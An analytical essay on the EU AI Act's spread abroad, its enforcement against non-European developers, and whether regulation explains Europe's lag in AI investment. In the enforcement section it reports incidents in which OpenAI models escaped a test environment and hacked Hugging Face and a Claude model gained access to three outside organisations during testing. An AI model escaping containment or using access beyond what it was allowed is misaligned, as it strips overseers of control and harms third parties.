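Like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 regulates models rather than their uses. But it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law, according to research cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues,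 2026). Its duty to publish a safety framework resembles one in the EU's code of practice, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such frameworks before either text existed, so California and the EU may both have copied the companies.

Elsewhere, Bologa found that Peru had passed laws close to the European model and that Canada and Brazil had drafted similar ones. Canada's bill lapsed when its parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Switzerland chose targeted changes to existing laws. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but Norway belongs to the EU's single market, so its adoption is weak evidence of the law's appeal.

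Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU has exported some vocabulary, though, since the legal concept of "general-purpose AI" comes from the AI Act.

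Bologa attributes the poor record to the Act's complexity, the cost of compliance before launch, and a general preference for lighter rules. The EU's own delays probably made it worse. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some governments to wait for good results before copying the rules, and the high-risk duties have produced none. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reports that, before the postponement, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, warned that constant talk of rewriting the law damaged Brussels' reputation as a serious rule-setter. By September 2026, the *New York Times* was calling the Act a cautionary tale, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

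Critics also point to the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries did sign, including China. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the declaration was not binding and did not ask anyone to adopt the AI Act, so China could sign without changing any laws. The American refusal matters more for diplomacy, another way for EU rules to spread, which the EU is still pursuing. It has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

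### What the code of practice changed

Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) points out that governments may not need to copy the Act if companies treat it as their default standard. The best place to look for such a default is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

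Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to comply with the Act by other means. No big Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Whether the signatories changed anything outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues set out both arguments:

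- Christoph (2026) thinks developers can split compliance by market. They rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR, but an AI model can stay the same everywhere while Europeans get fuller documentation. Producing two sets of documents is cheap compared with training a model.
- Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the code apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for those who signed.

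Both can be right about different chapters of the code. If a developer makes a model refuse to help with a biological weapon, it has little reason to sell Americans a version that helps. But a confidential report to Brussels does nothing for American customers. Nobody has shown that a signatory adopted a safety measure worldwide because of the code. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, so it is very hard to distinguish European influence from what they would have done anyway.

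*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, only 13% of which had a formal AI governance framework. Of the companies with a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. By these figures, roughly 96 companies outside the EU cited the Act, about 3% of the sample.

Hajdari writes that these firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many of them probably do, since it covers any company whose AI is used in the EU. Citing a law in a company report is also a long way from changing a product. Only 12.4% of the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions. And with earlier EU rules for online platforms, some American firms changed only the services they offered in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the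 Brussels Effect?*

### Enforcement against companies based elsewhere

Organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI have a different reason to value the Act. They worry about models that escape human control or help people build weapons, and the Act gives a public authority power over the companies that make such models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

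The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had also disclosed that a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

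On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations face a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc also reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission's powers may not cover the testing stage, when these models did their damage.

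In November, three AI safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders for full enforcement in an open letter. They wanted the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims. That capacity is small, with 36 staff in the EU's model evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

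When von der Leyen pledged in September 2026 that Europe would shape the AI race, sceptics in the European Parliament answered that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should focus on how people use AI.

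The Brussels Effect could apply to AI developers based outside Europe, because it was always a theory about foreign companies that want European customers. But the threat to close the market has to be credible. If the Commission banned a leading American model, European businesses would lose access, as they did when Washington cut them off for 19 days in June. A fine is more plausible, though it could still provoke the US government.

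### Who gains when the rules spread

Even successful enforcement would mainly bind American companies, which would not by itself help European firms sell anything. The GDPR has spread further abroad than the AI Act, yet American companies still dominate online advertising and cloud computing.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the AI Office, argues that the rules bring a commercial advantage. It says a single law for 27 countries saves growing companies from dealing with different national rules, and firms that comply early avoid having to withdraw and rebuild products after launch. The comparison with America partly supports this, since more than 28 US states had passed AI-related laws by the end of 2025, according to eTrade for all. But an American company selling in Europe benefits from the same single law and can spread its legal costs over more sales. Mistral also got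 no head start from the code, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it the same summer.

Foreign laws that borrow only part of the Act help even less. A German supplier that has passed a full European assessment has little legal advantage in Seoul over a Korean rival that has filed a risk review. California's law may not apply to Mistral, since Schwab and colleagues place its models below the 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's extra duties start at a tenth of that, so a European developer can be subject to them at home but not to California's law.

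Medical devices are a more promising case. European manufacturers already sell them worldwide, hospitals have good reason to care about safety, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably apply the EU's requirements abroad. A European certificate that foreign hospitals or regulators accepted could save manufacturers a second round of tests and give them something to advertise. Europe needs organisations to issue such certificates, but World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* says it had largely failed to designate them for the AI Act. The article predicts that assessors will fall back on methods from the countries where the systems were built, mainly the United States. European manufacturers might then have to use American tests to show that they comply with European law.

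## How far Europe lags, and whether its rules are the cause

So far, Europe's rules seem to have won its AI firms few extra customers at home or abroad. Critics go further and say the rules are the reason Europe has so few leading AI firms.

### The size of the gap

Europe is furthest behind on private investment and models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $20.9 billion into European ones, including British ones.

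| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Part of it in generative AI | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | $3.2bn |
| Growth in private investment since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |

In generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, American companies raised 51 times as much as European ones. In the rest of AI, they raised about seven times as much. A few large deals account for much of the gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, nearly twice as much as all European AI companies together.

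Sources differ on the trend within Europe. S&P Global (2026) found that investors based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than the year before, though in fewer deals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds no rebound above the 2021 level in the 27 member states. Both findings can be true because 2021 was a boom year for venture capital.

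One of the two European models came from France and the other from the UK, so the EU's total was one. The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand. Another judge might have included a few more European ones, but hardly enough to match China's 30. China produced those models with less private money than Europe had. State money makes up some of the difference. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

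Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Germany and France used to be among the leaders in high-performance computing, and Epoch AI attributes their decline largely to the rise of big technology companies, most of them American. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe has no company that buys chips on that scale.

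Europe does much better on people. By Stanford HAI's count, Switzerland has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, Sweden 81, and Finland and the Netherlands 78 each. The United States has 65, Germany 58 and France 27. (A researcher at Google's Zurich office presumably counts as Swiss.)

The older fear was that leading researchers would leave Europe. In April 2018 the scientists behind ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, warned in an open letter that most of the top laboratories and the best places to take a doctorate were in North America. They wanted a European institute that could offer leading researchers comparable conditions. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to America has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025 Germany lost only slightly more of them than it gained, and France gained as many as it lost.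 These figures count a recent graduate the same as the inventor of a new method, so they could miss the losses that worried ELLIS most.

The whole AI industry depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. *Europe 2031* predicts that a shortage of these machines will slow the growth of AI compute. ASML is also the only European company among the world's 25 most valuable, according to *Europe's Tech Strategy* (Jamison, 2025). But its machines don't give Europe a supply of AI chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading ones.

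### The case against the rules

Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, blames a "regulatory maze" for Europe's lag. His main example is a clash between two EU laws. The Digital Services Act pushes online platforms to share data with researchers, while the GDPR restricts what they may do with personal data. TikTok has complained that it may be unable to obey both. The complaint is fair, but it does little to explain why Europe has so few AI developers.

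In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He argued that the GDPR makes it expensive to assemble large data sets for training AI, and that national authorities apply the law inconsistently. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

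People who quote Draghi against regulation often omit that he gave at least as much weight to the shortage of risk capital and to a single market still divided along national lines. He called for additional investment of at least €750 billion a year. He also reported that, of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over $1 billion, nearly 30% had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Entrepreneurs may move to escape European rules, but also to find American investors and customers.

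Executives blame the AI Act more directly. In June 2023 more than 150 of them, from companies such as Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter against the European Parliament's draft. They warned that strict rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, would drive innovative companies abroad and scare off investors. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the Act.

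In November 2023, between the two letters, France, Germany and Italy also pushed for lighter rules. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Two of the governments had domestic developers to consider, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final Act kept legal duties for foundation models but exempted open ones from some of the paperwork.

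Several of these critics had money at stake. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped to organise the 2023 letter, was an adviser to Mistral and owned shares in it. Prosus' *Europe* complains of the cumulative burden that the AI Act, the GDPR and other laws place on start-ups, and Prosus is a technology investor. Such people know the cost of compliance better than most outsiders, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, recommend particular suspicion when large incumbents want to abolish a rule that smaller, younger firms want to keep. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project.)

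At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. His message, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarizes it, was that the EU was "late to the race" because of its digital rules. Vance also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules for American technology companies, which would also gain from lighter European rules.

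### Older causes of the lag

Anu Bradford, the law professor behind the Brussels Effect, thinks the critics have the wrong cause. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the technology gap comes from deeper differences between the American and European economies. Bradford has since summarised them as five:

- **A fragmented market.** Amazon began by selling English-language books to the whole of the United States. A European bookseller faced many languages and many sets of national laws.
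- **Shallow capital markets.** European start-ups can often raise their first money at home, but they struggle in later rounds. American pension funds and universities put far more into risky young companies.
- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** Failure costs European founders more, so fewer take big risks.
- **Rigid labour markets.** Start-ups hesitate to offer generous pay when it is hard to dismiss people. Some countries also enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, which California does not.
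- **Less skilled immigration.** Immigrants founded or co-founded 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups, by one count she cites.

The EU lags the United States in venture capital. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, cite figures that put venture capital at 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. A developer needs funds of that size to train a frontier model.

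Most of the causes Bradford gives for Europe's lag also involve law. Governments write bankruptcy codes, dismissal rules and visa conditions, and the EU's 27 national governments help keep its market fragmented. So the dispute is partly about which rules hold Europe back. Repealing the AI Act would not remove any of these causes.

Bradford also notes that until about 2010 the EU regulated digital companies much as the United States did, yet Europe still produced no Google. Tal Zarsky, who reviewed her article for Jotwell, calls this argument intriguing but thinks critics can counter it. One obvious counter is that a lag can begin for one reason and continue for another. The early failure still matters for AI today, because the American companies that came to dominate the internet now pay for most of the chips used for AI.

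The AI Act is too recent to have caused most of the gap, which was already growing in the EU auditors' figures for 2018 to 2020, and its high-risk duties have yet to apply. In 2025, the first year in which parts of the Act applied, European investment rose slightly, but American investment more than doubled, going from between five and six times Europe's to almost fourteen times. The United States also widened its lead over nearly every other country, including Japan, which attracted just $1.1 billion even though its 2025 AI law carries no penalties.

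Firms can still react to rules before they apply. When appliedAI, a German initiative, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU because of the coming AI Act, though the survey doesn't show how many did either. Other digital rules already apply. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and Meta postponed its European AI assistant in 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. In both cases the GDPR held back an American company, which might even have helped a European rival.

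European rules do not always hurt European industry. Meyers and de Streel credit the EU's decision to mandate the GSM mobile-phone standard with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. But they are more doubtful about digital rules than about environmental ones, because digital innovation moves faster and often comes from unexpected firms.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR offers better evidence than the AI Act because it has applied since May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, before and after the law took effect. If the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra fall in EU deals is the effect of the law.

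INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The fall was about 31% for firms that relied more on data and 30.3% for firms up to three years old. A strong American market in 2018 might explain part of the fall, but a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The effect was largest in the first six months, and the study covers less than a year under the law, so it can't show whether the decline lasted.

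The 2025 follow-up by Jia and colleagues suggests that an investor's distance from a deal matters. Deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join a deal as a junior partner to a European one, presumably because a local investor could judge the legal risk better. Europe is short of large funds, so losing American lead investors is a serious problem.

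The second study reports a larger effect but is easier to criticise. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimated that the loss of choice would cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32% in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

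In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied that Google was clearing outdated and poor-quality apps out of its store at the same time. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which was also available to European users, had no similar drop. This badly weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but the law still had some effect. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

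The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to far fewer companies than the GDPR, which affects almost every company that holds customer data. The average AI firm should therefore feel the Act less than the GDPR, though a start-up that makes hiring software may feel it more. The first venture study found that the GDPR had a much smaller effect on investment between its adoption in 2016 and its application in 2018 than afterwards. If investors treat the AI Act the same way, most of its effect is still to come, and steady investment before December 2027 is only weak evidence that the Act won't reduce it.

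The effect seems too small to support the critics' case, though. Suppose EU rules cut investment in European AI by 26.1%, as much as the GDPR seems to have cut the number of deals. Without the rules, Europe would have attracted about $28 billion in 2025 instead of $21 billion, and the United States would still have attracted ten times as much. Losses can build up over time, since a firm that never started in 2018 can't raise a large round in 2025, but they would have to build up a great deal to explain a gap of this size.

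### Compliance costs and the firms that never start

The Commission's own estimates suggest that complying with the AI Act is cheap. Its 2021 impact assessment estimated that for an average high-risk system, which costs €170,000 to develop, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000–7,500. The total is at most €14,500, or about $17,000 at $1.16 to the euro. It would take more than 15 million such systems for compliance costs to equal the 2025 investment gap between the United States and Europe, which was $265 billion.

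Critics answer that a small company without a quality-management system must first set one up, which could cost up to €330,000, according to the study behind the assessment. That could raise the bill to €344,500, or about $400,000. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies worldwide in 2025. If all of them paid this bill, the total would be $1.4 billion, or about half a percent of the gap.

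This arithmetic shows that company spending on compliance is not why Europe is behind. But it leaves out companies that were never founded. In the model Janßen and colleagues use, a developer launches a product only if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost, and a new law can change whether it does.

Suppose an imaginary start-up wants to make hiring software. Development costs €1.9 million, and the company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth €20 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is €2 million, so the project is just worth trying. Compliance would add €344,500, raising the total cost above the expected value. If the founders give up for that reason, they pay nothing for compliance and so never appear in an estimate of compliance costs, but Europe still loses a one-in-ten chance of a €20 million company.

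The law only stops projects that seemed barely worth starting, but some of those would have done very well. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. Nobody has a good count of the AI start-ups Europe has lost this way. The effect matters much less for frontier models, since a $400,000 cost would not stop a company about to spend hundreds of millions on training.

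### Britain's lighter rules

The United Kingdom is the closest comparison to a Europe without the AI Act. After leaving the EU, it decided in 2023 to let existing regulators apply a set of principles to AI instead of passing a similar law. In 2025 its AI companies received $5.9 billion in private investment, compared with $4.4 billion in France and $3.9 billion in Germany, according to Stanford HAI. It also had 172 newly funded AI companies, almost as many as France and Germany together.

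The OECD's figures for venture capital, a narrower category, give critics of the Act more support. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* that by this measure the whole EU barely matched the UK in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Stanford's data, in which European countries other than the UK attracted about $15 billion.

However, the British lead is older than the difference in rules. From 2013 to 2025, the UK attracted about twice as much investment as Germany and more than twice as much as France. In 2025 alone, it attracted only one and a half times as much as Germany and a third more than France. If the AI Act were driving investors to the UK, the lead should have grown. A single year can be unrepresentative, though, and Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 probably made up nearly half of that year's French total.

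Britain has lighter AI rules than the EU, but it also lags far behind the United States. American AI companies attracted about ten times as much investment per inhabitant as British ones, and Britain produced one notable AI model in 2025, the same number as France.

Britain differs from its neighbours in many other ways. It has London's financial markets, the English language and Google DeepMind, which started in London years before Brexit. Its government has also bought more AI, with $1.6 billion of public contracts between 2013 and 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France, by Stanford HAI's count. Brexit, however, made it harder for British companies to sell to the EU and hire from it. Comparing Britain with the EU also can't show the effect of all the EU's rules, because Britain kept most of the GDPR, and British companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU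 will have to comply with the AI Act.
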